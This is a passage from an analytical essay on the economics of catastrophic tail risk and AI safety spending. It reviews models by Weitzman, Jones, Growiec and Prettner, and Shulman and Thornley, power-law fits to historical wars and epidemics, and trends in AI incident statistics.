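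A tail index of 50 can give an infinite expectation because of the change of unit. The probability that C^−η exceeds t falls roughly as (ln t)^−50, which is eventually slower than any power of t. Weitzman's result also holds for a wide range of distributions other than the bell curve, including some in which losses would be limited if s were known.

### Objections, and the floor under consumption

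In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only for special combinations of tails and preferences. Those preferences imply that people would give up nearly everything to remove an arbitrarily small chance of zero consumption, which no society does. Nordhaus added that a climate catastrophe requires a failure of policy as well as bad luck with the climate, since governments can learn and change course.

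In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also from 2011, Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit. If that value has a limit, its expectation is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For instance, with the earlier 1% yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, a power-law tail with α = 1.5 gives 30 expected deaths a year, while an exponential tail with an average of 11,000 deaths per event gives 110.

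Weitzman had already accepted that some limit is necessary, and his model sets a floor under consumption, below which people die. He derives the floor from a parameter λ, which for an individual is the value of a statistical life (the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death) divided by yearly consumption. He puts this at about 100. For civilization as a whole, λ is presumably much larger, but nobody knows how much. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% of present consumption for λ = 100 and 0.1% for λ = 1,000.

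The floor makes every quantity finite, but the results depend on its level. In this model, with η = 2, removing a probability q of ruin is worth a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of consumption. For q = 0.5%, that share is 33% if λ = 100, 83% if λ = 1,000 and 98% if λ = 10,000.

More data reduce this dependence only if the floor is held fixed. Suppose the probability that consumption falls below c is proportional to (ln 1/c)^−20. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% makes an extra unit of consumption at the floor 100 times as valuable but cuts the probability of reaching it by a factor of about 3,300, so the floor matters less. Lowering it from 0.01% to 0.001% also multiplies the value by 100 but cuts the probability only by a factor of 87. Lowering the floor further continues to raise the total.

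Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the theorem does not justify unlimited spending, but Weitzman is also right that a limit chosen for convenience can determine the answer. The limit's effect depends on how well people know the tail. Weitzman compares climate change with asteroids, for which orbits and past collisions provide much more evidence, and lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible candidates for the same analysis. In 2009, he thought them less worrying than climate change, but advanced AI is closer to climate change than to asteroids in how much data and prior knowledge are available.

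### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at about $10 million, the figure US agencies use when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

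In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which strikes at the end of a period of T years. The person places no value on future generations. If people spend a share s of GDP each year, the remaining risk is

δ(s) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Ts)].

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline values are δ₀ = 1%, φ = 0.5, ξ = 0.5 and T = 10. The baseline also assumes that a life is worth 180 years of consumption, a parameter that corresponds to Weitzman's λ.

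In Jones's baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises from the baseline to 29.5% if the model also values one future generation as large as the present one. Across 10 million simulations with randomly drawn parameters, the best share averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

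The baseline figure is inconsistent with the value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person but lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch appears to arise because the model includes ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If it included all ten years of lost consumption, even the first dollar spent in the baseline would yield only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best level of spending would be zero. The spending shares in the other scenarios and in the simulations are too high for the same reason.

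Safety spending may still be worthwhile after this correction, depending on its effectiveness, for which Jones has no data. With the baseline values for risk and the value of life, spending breaks even when 1% of one year's GDP removes about 0.8% of the total risk. The baseline assumes that it removes about 0.35%. A few cheap and effective projects could easily exceed the 0.8% rate even if a program costing 15.8% of GDP could not.

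### Where the harm lies on the curve

Extinction is the only loss in Jones's model, so its exceedance curve is flat. The probability of more than t deaths is 1% for every t below the total population and zero above it. For 8 billion people, the area under the curve is 80 million expected deaths over the decade. The layer from 1 billion to 8 billion deaths contributes 87.5% of this, and the first million deaths contribute about 0.01%.

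Exceedance curves never rise, so this flat curve is the lowest one consistent with a 1% extinction risk, and adding smaller catastrophes increases expected harm. A separate 10% chance of a disaster that kills 1 million people would add 100,000 expected deaths, raising the total by about 0.1%. A 10% chance of 100 million deaths would add 10 million, raising it by 12.5%.

The smaller disasters would matter much more if extinction were less likely. At a probability of one in a million, extinction would contribute only 8,000 expected deaths, and the 10% chance of 1 million deaths would contribute over 12 times as much. A precaution that prevents smaller disasters may also be worth its cost whatever the extinction risk is, and survivors of these disasters can learn from them and respond.

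### What the discussants questioned

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that what people would pay to prevent extinction can be inferred from the value of a single life. Jones assumes that the loss from extinction equals the sum of the individual losses. Preventing extinction also differs from road safety and vaccines, which mainly protect the people who pay for them, because one country's work protects every other country too. Governments may therefore leave the expense to others, or even take more risks with AI while rivals hold back.

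Chevalier tests the point on asteroids. The United States has spent, by a generous estimate, $3 billion on planetary defense, and Chevalier guesses that this halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years and 340 million people, the spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. The calculation treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Excluding such impacts raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official one. This is evidence about what governments will pay, but it doesn't settle what they should pay, and Chevalier suggests that the public may find low probabilities hard to judge.

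In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks about existential catastrophes that do not end in death, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. A curve measured in deaths leaves these out. Lashkari also points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops, so their cost includes lost benefits from AI as well as money spent.

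Lashkari also asks about people who dislike not knowing the probabilities. They might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. If the plausible range for extinction ran from 0.1% to 10%, they would plan for 10%, whereas someone who maximizes expected value would plan for the average. Weitzman argues that averaging over an unknown scale already produces much of this caution, without a separate rule.

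### Bounded and unbounded benefits

Jones takes the development of AI as given. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) asks whether a planner acting for humanity should develop transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work better than people. In one scenario, the AI either causes extinction at once or raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year forever. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and extinction has a utility of zero.

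The largest extinction risk the planner would accept depends mainly on η. With η = 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, because the total benefits of endless growth are infinite. This is the dismal theorem in reverse, with an unlimited gain in place of an unlimited loss. With η = 1, which makes utility the logarithm of consumption, the limit is about 45%. With η = 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, it is 0.28%.

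The large drop occurs because utility has an upper bound when η is above 1. For η = 1.5 the bound is 2, and in these calculations present consumption provides about 1.99. Even unlimited wealth could add less than 0.01, while extinction would remove nearly 2.

That result, like Weitzman's, depends on a floor. Utility is zero at subsistence, and the published figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. The table shows what the same formula gives for other ratios of current consumption to subsistence, with the growth and discount rates held fixed.

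| Present consumption as a multiple of subsistence | Accepted risk, η = 1 | Accepted risk, η = 1.5 | Accepted risk, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 64% | 6.2% | 0.54% |
| 12 | 75% | 18% | 4.5% |

For η = 1.5, the first row implies that humanity's future is worth about 14,400 years of present consumption. Jones values a person's remaining life at 180 years of consumption, which would correspond to a ratio of about 12. A planner who used Jones's valuation would therefore accept a risk of about 18%, compared with the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner report. Jones's figure is for one life and theirs is for an endless future, but the comparison shows how strongly the acceptable risk depends on the valuation used.

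Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for safety if AI development cannot be stopped. With η = 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. These sums measure the benefit of complete safety, whether or not any available program could provide it.

### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from specific measures and their costs. They want to show that governments should do more to prevent catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they derive a risk of about 1.85% per decade from published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. At that level of risk, the average American has about a 1% chance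 per decade of dying in such a catastrophe.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (Shulman and Thornley) proposes a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assumes that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans and at least a 5/9 chance that each would die in such a catastrophe, the package would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range, the benefit would be $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive.

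With less cautious inputs (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost. But the benefits would fall below the cost if the reduction were less than about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley justify their figure of 0.1 points by arguing that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds that fit present evidence. This is a judgment about how effective the spending is, which also determines Jones's result. They assume that spending about 1.4% of one year's US GDP reduces the risk by 0.1 points, while in Jones's baseline the same spending reduces it by about 0.005 points. Their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, but a twentyfold gap still shows how little economists know about the effectiveness of such spending.

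The risk reduction needed to justify the AI spending alone is much smaller. Shulman and Thornley allocate at most $10 billion of their package to AI safety and governance. Under their cautious assumptions, this spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000.

Their curve, like Jones's, leaves out smaller disasters, which they say understates the benefits. For example, one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics of this size have happened about once a century, so those measures can pass a cost-benefit test based on the historical record, without any assumption about the far tail.

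Shulman and Thornley reject the common argument that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. They say that this argument "overshoots", since it would also justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They prefer to count what people now alive are willing to pay to reduce the risk, including anything they choose to pay for the sake of later generations.

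### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

Many people doubt that a tiny probability of vast harm should influence decisions. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, a dialogue from 2009, illustrates the worry with an unarmed mugger who promises an enormous reward tomorrow in return for a wallet today. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, however unlikely the victim thinks it is that the mugger will pay. A story about an immense catastrophe could determine a decision based on expected value in the same way.

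One response is to ignore probabilities below a cutoff. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends the idea with a cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The rule removes the area under the exceedance curve beyond the point where the curve drops below the cutoff. This changes expected harm most when the tail is heavy, which is also when the estimate depends most on the tail assumption. In the running example with α = 0.5, Buffon's cutoff removes everything above 10 million deaths, and expected harm falls from 56,559 deaths a year to 1,990. With α = 1.5 it falls only from 30 to about 26.

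The result also depends on the time period and on how causes are grouped. A yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 falls below Buffon's cutoff, but over a century it becomes a 0.5% chance, which is above the cutoff. A 1% risk made up of 1,000 separate causes would be ignored if the cutoff were applied to each cause. Using the exceedance curve avoids this second problem because the curve combines all causes, but the result still depends on the time period chosen. Weitzman calls such cutoffs arbitrary and rejects treating "small and imprecise" probabilities as exactly zero.

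Defenders of expected value sometimes compare reducing extinction risk to ordinary safety rules, which lower each person's risk by tiny amounts. The comparison is only partly sound. A rule that lowers every American's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million will save about 330 lives in a typical year, because the individual risks are largely independent, whereas lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in a million will almost certainly save nobody. Someone can consistently support the first policy and doubt the second, but they then need a reason to treat equal expected harms differently.

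Another response is to put a ceiling on how bad an outcome can be. Suppose one more death after t deaths has weight e^(−t/B), so total badness cannot exceed B. For α = 0.5, the expected total is equivalent to about 550 deaths a year if B is 1 million and about 5,600 if B is 100 million. The choice of B affects the result much as the choice of a cap on deaths does, and it is just as hard to make. The ceiling is also morally uncomfortable, because with B at 1 million, the 10-millionth victim counts for less than a ten-thousandth as much as the first.

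*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows that every way of evaluating small chances of enormous losses has implausible implications. A 0.99% chance of 10 million deaths seems worse than a 1% chance of 1 million. The same comparison can be repeated, each time lowering the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplying the deaths by ten. After about 1,600 steps the probability is below one in a billion, yet each prospect seemed worse than the one before. Anyone who denies that the last prospect is worse than the first must either reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" is transitive. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* argues that accepting that the last prospect is worse is less strange than the alternatives.

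However, the argument needs harms that can grow without limit. If harm means deaths among people now alive, the chain ends after four steps, at about 8 billion deaths. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone contributes only 8 expected deaths, too few to dominate most decisions. Tiny probabilities dominate when the measure of harm also counts vast numbers of possible future people, which is the case that Shulman and Thornley avoid.

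Several published estimates of AI risk are far too large to count as tiny. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner list 0.38% for a group of skilled forecasters, which is 38 times Buffon's cutoff of 0.01%, though the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate falls below the cutoff. Such estimates may be unreliable, but that is a different objection from saying the risk is too small to matter. Someone who gives a 10% chance that the true risk is 5%, and otherwise thinks it is zero, should still put the risk at 0.5%.

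A single precaution can have a tiny effect on a substantial risk. A risk reduction of 1 in 65,000 would justify Shulman and Thornley's AI spending. That reduction is below Buffon's cutoff, although the risk itself is well above it. A government that ignored every reduction of that size could reject a hundred such precautions one by one, even if together they would lower the risk by 0.15 percentage points.

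## Records of past losses

The cost-benefit models take the probability of a catastrophe as an input. Researchers can estimate it by fitting a curve to past losses. AI has caused few large losses so far, so they also use records of wars, epidemics and attacks, some of which cover 2,000 years. Such a record can determine the exceedance curve up to about the size of its largest event, but much of the expected harm usually comes from larger losses.

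### Wars and the shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 armed conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They scaled each death toll up to today's population. China's Three Kingdoms wars of the third century killed about 38 million of the world's roughly 202 million people, so they count as 1.35 billion deaths. No other conflict on the list killed a larger share of humanity.

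Above 145,000 deaths, the rescaled tolls fit a power-law tail with an index of 0.63. Without a cap, the expected toll would be infinite, but no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that the limit moves to infinity. If Y is the toll, L the smallest toll considered and H the world population (7.2 billion in 2015), the stretched toll is

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

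The transformation barely changes small tolls. A toll of 73 million, roughly that of the Second World War, becomes 73.4 million, and 1 billion becomes 1.08 billion. But 7 billion becomes 25.8 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. Because the transformed toll, Z, has no upper limit, they can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to it in the usual way. They then convert the fitted curve back into real deaths, which gives a finite average.

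They call this average the shadow mean because averaging the recorded tolls does not reveal it. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, it is 36.9 million, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. Putting their published parameters into their formula instead gives about 30.5 million, 1.7 times the recorded average. In the unscaled data, 331 conflicts pass the comparable threshold of 25,000 deaths, or about one every six years. At that rate, the shadow mean implies about 6 million expected deaths a year, and the recorded average about 2.9 million.

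Cirillo and Taleb show that the result is not very sensitive to errors in the data. They dropped conflicts at random and resampled the list 100,000 times, and fewer than 0.5% of the resampled lists gave an index of 1 or more. Raising the cap to 9 billion also has little effect, increasing the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. The shape of the curve near the cap matters much more. Under the published parameters, about 40% of the shadow mean comes from tolls above 1.35 billion, which is higher than the toll of any war on the list. The same curve gives each conflict above the threshold about a 1 in 1,200 chance of killing more than 7 billion people. Resampling cannot test this part of the curve, because every resampled list is drawn from the same wars.

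### Epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb apply the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed at least 1,000 people each. The median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimate a tail index of 0.62 and a shadow mean of 20.1 million, against a recorded average of 13.9 million. Replacing that recorded average with the shadow mean raises the expected toll across all 72 epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million.

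These shadow means appear to be too low. With the published scale for tolls above 200,000, the formula gives about 57 million deaths per large epidemic and about 20 million per epidemic overall. The reported 20.1 million seems to already include the 35% chance of passing the threshold, and the paper then multiplies by that chance again. The estimate of the index is also imprecise because it is based on 25 epidemics. Values from about 0.4 to 1.7 are consistent with its standard error, and an index above 1 would make the mean finite even without a cap.

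Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputes that the data show a power law. A lognormal curve fits all 72 epidemics well, and simulated lognormal data pass the graphical tests that Cirillo and Taleb used as evidence of a power law. The estimated index also keeps rising as the threshold goes up, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths, as expected from a lognormal. A power law describes the data about as well as a lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

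In theory the difference is enormous, because a lognormal always has a finite mean, but it mostly disappears once world population caps the toll. With a cap of 7.7 billion, Corral's fitted lognormal gives a mean of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, compared with about 20 million for the power law. Both are several times the recorded average, so an analyst can accept Corral's criticism and still conclude that the record understates expected harm. The longer paper *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) makes the same case against the power law but grants that the power law is the more cautious choice for managing risk. It also lists ten Spanish epidemics between 1283 and 1800 that are missing from the data, and suggests that the data have similar gaps for other countries.

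Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger set of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. They measured each epidemic's intensity, its deaths per year as a share of world population, and found a tail index of 0.71. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments changed the course of later epidemics. The shape of the distribution seemed constant across the centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. The expected wait for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was 91 years at the time and is 400 years now. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider possible, the wait would fall to 127 years.

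Marani and colleagues give no expected loss, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If each epidemic lasts one year, the power law holds up to the death of everyone, and 8 billion people are alive, expected deaths are about 1.7 million a year, nearly four fifths of them from epidemics worse than the one in 1918. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extend the curve that far themselves and estimate that the expected wait for a pandemic that kills most of humanity is now less than 12,000 years. Such pandemics alone would contribute at least 333,000 expected deaths a year.

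Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, integrate an exceedance curve for influenza, as in the area formula, and get a lower estimate of 720,000 deaths a year. They put the yearly cost at about $500 billion, or 0.6% of global income, counting both lost income and the value of the lives lost. Earlier studies that counted only income had put it at about $80 billion. Most of the expected loss again comes from rare, severe pandemics, but their formula implies a tail index of 4/3. With an index above 1, the far tail adds little, and only a few percent of the area under the curve corresponds to death tolls above the world's population.

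The historical record does not show which index is right. Six influenza pandemics since 1700 each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of humanity. For more severe pandemics, Fan and colleagues fitted their curve to results from an insurance industry model, so their lower total comes partly from that model's estimate of the tail.

### Biological attacks and cyber losses

Records of deliberate attacks are shorter and have been extrapolated further. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses a tail index of 0.5 from earlier work on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons. If one attack happens each year and kills at least one person, the chance that it kills more than 5 billion is 5 billion to the power −0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in ten attacks that deadly would eventually lead to extinction, which gives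 a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare, with an index of 0.41 from wars between 1820 and 1997, gives 0.5 in a million.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this extrapolation naive and use it only to compare orders of magnitude. With a cap of 8 billion deaths, the same assumptions imply about 179,000 expected deaths a year, of which the layers up to 1,000 deaths contribute only 62. The list they cite has 42 bioterrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, with five deaths in total, all from the anthrax letters of 2001. That is about 0.1 deaths a year, less than a millionth of the extrapolated figure.

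Part of the gap comes from the starting point of the curve. Only one of the 42 incidents killed anyone, so a rate of one deadly attack a year is too high by a factor of about 40. Correcting this lowers the expected harm to about 4,300 deaths a year. The index may also be too low for deaths, since the work behind it seems to count injuries as well. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the attacks by the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan as an example with more than 1,000 casualties. Even with such corrections, the record isn't evidence about attacks that kill billions, and the estimate still assumes that the same curve describes a poisoned letter and an engineered pandemic.

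Cyber losses are a closer analogy for AI, because many AI incidents involve software and attackers. Chen and Wang's review gives tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. With an index of 0.65, each tenfold layer contributes about 2.2 times as much expected loss as the one below it. Losses above $1 million then average about $70 million if no loss can exceed $10 billion, and about $360 million if the cap is $1 trillion. Any particular cap is harder to justify for financial losses than for deaths, which cannot exceed the number of people alive.

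### Whether the tail thins out

Many of these fits assume that the power law continues almost to the point where everyone dies. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Vasco Grilo argues that real tails thin out well before that, so a power law fitted to ordinary wars greatly overstates the risk of extinction. In his data for 1400 to 2000, war deaths average 0.09% of world population a year, which would be about 7 million deaths a year today. Three quarters of that average comes from the 22% of years in which war killed more than 0.1% of humanity.

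Grilo fitted power laws (Pareto distributions) to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years, and 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years. The last column of the table shows each probability of extinction multiplied by 8 billion.

| Fit | Yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths a year from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, 32 worst years | 0.0000000009% | 0.07 |
| Power law, years above about 0.1% | about 0.001% | 80,000 |
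| Power law, worst 48% of years | about 0.012% | 1 million |
| Generalized Pareto, worst 10% of years | 0.035% | 2.8 million |
| Median of all types, worst 10% of years | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all types, worst 10% of years | 0.59% | 47 million |

Grilo puts the most weight on the first row, since the worst years should be the most informative about extinction and 32 points seem enough for a reliable fit. It is doubtful that 32 points are enough, because the worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century and many of the points probably come from a single war, the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which makes them far from independent. These years are also the worst only because Grilo corrects for missing records. The correction multiplies recorded deaths in the 1630s by about 12, and it relies on guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called them "not much better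 than a wild-assed guess". Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

Grilo attributes the thinning of the tail to the limit set by world population. That cannot be the main cause, because the curve steepens at about 0.1% of humanity and the worst year reached only 1%. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, which accounts for the limit, changes a 1% loss only to 1.005%. Other factors, such as exhausted armies or peace negotiations, could limit wars at that scale, but they need not limit a pandemic or an AI system in the same way. Counting deaths by year also makes the tail thinner, since a war that kills 5% of humanity over ten years appears as ten years of 0.5%.

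Other data show less thinning in the tail. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, which covers several kinds of disaster, finds that among catastrophes that kill at least 1% of the population, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the death rate. A loss of 1% occurs about twice a century and a loss of 10% about once in five centuries. A few tails get heavier at the far end. For epidemics since 1960, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) fits a tail index of 1.05 and finds outliers larger than the fitted tail predicts, perhaps because another process amplified them.

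Even someone who finds Grilo's preferred fit convincing has to allow for the chance that it is wrong, and that chance determines the expected harm. If an analyst gives 99% weight to the first row of the table and 1% to the generalized Pareto, the probability of extinction becomes 3.5 in a million a year. That contributes 28,000 expected deaths a year, about 400,000 times as many as the first row alone. The analyst would have to be about 99.999999% sure that the generalized Pareto is wrong for the expected deaths to be close to those in the first row.

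Grilo offers a way to exclude the most extreme fits. At a yearly extinction risk of 5%, the highest that any but a few of the distribution types gave, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. This is a good argument against 5%, and even 0.59% would have left only a 3% chance. But at 0.035% the chance of survival is 81%, so the test does not exclude the generalized Pareto. Grilo also considers the generalized Pareto a much worse fit than the ordinary power law, which is a reason to give it little weight, but it still matters unless that weight is almost zero.

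### Incidents and usage of AI

AI's own record is short but directly relevant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, compares the growth of incidents with the growth of use. Its incident index averages four series: reports in the public AI Incident Database, enforcement figures from OpenAI, similar figures from Anthropic, and lawsuits. Its usage index combines users, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, or growth of about 100% and 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%.

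Trout and colleagues removed each series in turn, then each pair, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 cases, so the direction of the result does not depend on a single series. It is less clear what the fall means. The incident index mixes harms that happened, attempts that a company blocked and allegations in court. Companies that search harder for misuse report more of it, and businesses have reasons to hide their failures. The trend covers only three years, some series have no figures for 2023, and the usage data mostly concern consumers although the report is mainly about businesses.

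Comparing two figures from the same company avoids some of these problems. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. The ratio of public incident reports to business spending on AI models fell much more, because reports roughly doubled over two years in which spending grew 25-fold. The size of the improvement therefore depends on which measures are compared.

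Trout and colleagues also say that the index does not measure how losses are distributed, and they see signs that the largest losses are growing. The well-known case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that false statements in AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Several wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions. Trout and colleagues add that AI models can now find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, which could make much larger attacks possible.

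These examples were chosen because they are striking, and Trout and colleagues do not fit a curve to them. Some are claims that no court has yet upheld. The largest loss on record would tend to grow even if the distribution of losses stayed the same, because there are more incidents. With 3.77 times as many incidents, the largest loss would be about 3.77 times as big if the tail index is 1, and about 7.7 times as big if it is 0.65. Showing that the tail itself is getting heavier would require a list of losses, with dollar amounts, collected by the same rules each year.

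### Fewer failures, more expected harm

Expected harm can rise even as the rate of incidents falls. It equals the amount of use, times the number of incidents per unit of use, times the average harm per incident. On the figures above, use rose 19-fold and incidents per unit of use fell to about a fifth, so total harm would have risen 3.77-fold even if the average harm per incident had stayed the same.

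The average loss can also change a lot while most incidents look about the same. If losses follow a power law, a fall in α from 1.5 to 1.07 raises the average of losses above a threshold from 3 to about 15 times that threshold, enough to cancel the 80% improvement per unit of use. The median of those losses would rise only from 1.6 to 1.9 times the threshold, which could easily go unnoticed in a short record.

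Expected loss can rise even if the number of incidents falls. Suppose that AI systems cause 1,000 small failures in a year, at $10,000 each, and have a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of $1 billion. The expected loss is $11 million. A few years later, better models cause only 200 small failures, but they control more important systems, and the chance of the large loss has risen to 2%. The expected loss is now $22 million. In 98% of such years the large loss does not happen, and the record shows only an 80% drop in failures.

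The exceedance curve has dropped at small losses and risen at large ones. Incident counts measure the curve's height at small thresholds, where most incidents are. They are useful for deciding whether a chatbot is reliable enough to answer customers, but they can mislead a government worried about catastrophes because they can fall while the risk of a catastrophe rises.

### Which losses belong to AI

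Which losses rank as the largest from AI also depends on what counts as an AI loss. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026) reported it as the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. Binance traced the theft partly to one of its own AI tools, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools among the ways the attackers reached the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

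If an AI loss is any loss in which an AI system played a part, the theft is the largest in the record, at the full $6.3 billion. If one counts only the difference that AI made, the amount depends on what the attackers could have done without the tool. If they would have had an 80% chance of succeeding anyway, the AI share would be 20%, or about $1.3 billion. If one counts only losses that began with a failure or decision of an AI system, the theft is excluded, because people planned it and deceived other people to carry it out. The largest case among the examples from Trout and colleagues would then be the solar company's claim of tens of millions of dollars, unless the multibillion-dollar copyright suits over the training of AI models also count.

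Including or excluding the Binance theft changes any estimate based on the record. An invented list of 25 AI losses above $1 million, for example, totals $150 million and gives a Hill estimate of 1 for the tail index. Adding the theft raises the average loss 41-fold, from $6 million to $248 million. The estimated index falls only to 0.77, but if losses are capped at $1 trillion, that raises the fitted expected loss per incident about sevenfold, from about $15 million to about $100 million.

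Even the size of the loss is open to argument. Slashdot's *Binance Suffers Biggest Crypto Hack In History With $6.3 Billion Affected [UPDATE]* (2026) gives the company's estimate that about $3 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen, which might eventually halve the net loss. According to EconoTimes, Binance also said that 98% of the affected token assets had been replenished by the end of October. Replenishing them may protect customers, but someone else bears the loss unless the money is recovered from the thieves. A list of AI losses should probably show the gross amount, the recovered amount and the role of AI in separate columns, so that readers can decide for themselves what to count.

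### What the quiet years rule out

No disaster attributed to AI has killed a million people. How much this shows about the risk depends on how often such a disaster would have been expected. Similarly, Cirillo and Taleb found that wars with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random, the chance of 60 years without one is about 52%. They conclude that the decades since the Second World War do not show that large wars have become less likely.

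The record of widely used AI is much shorter. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the four years since ChatGPT's release without a million-death disaster exclude, at the 95% level, only yearly probabilities above about 53%. They barely help to choose between lower values. If the yearly probability were 10%, the chance of four years without such a disaster would be 66%, and if it were 0.01%, nearly 100%. Four years without one therefore shift the odds toward the lower probability by a factor of 1.5, while the expected harm from such disasters differs by a factor of 1,000.

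If the risk grows with use, the early years count for even less. When use grows by 350% a year, each year has 4.5 times as much use as the one before. All use so far then equals only about 1.3 years at the current level, however long the growth continues. A record of that length with no such disasters excludes, at the 95% level, only rates above 2.3 a year. New models with new abilities weaken the evidence further, because past use did not involve them.

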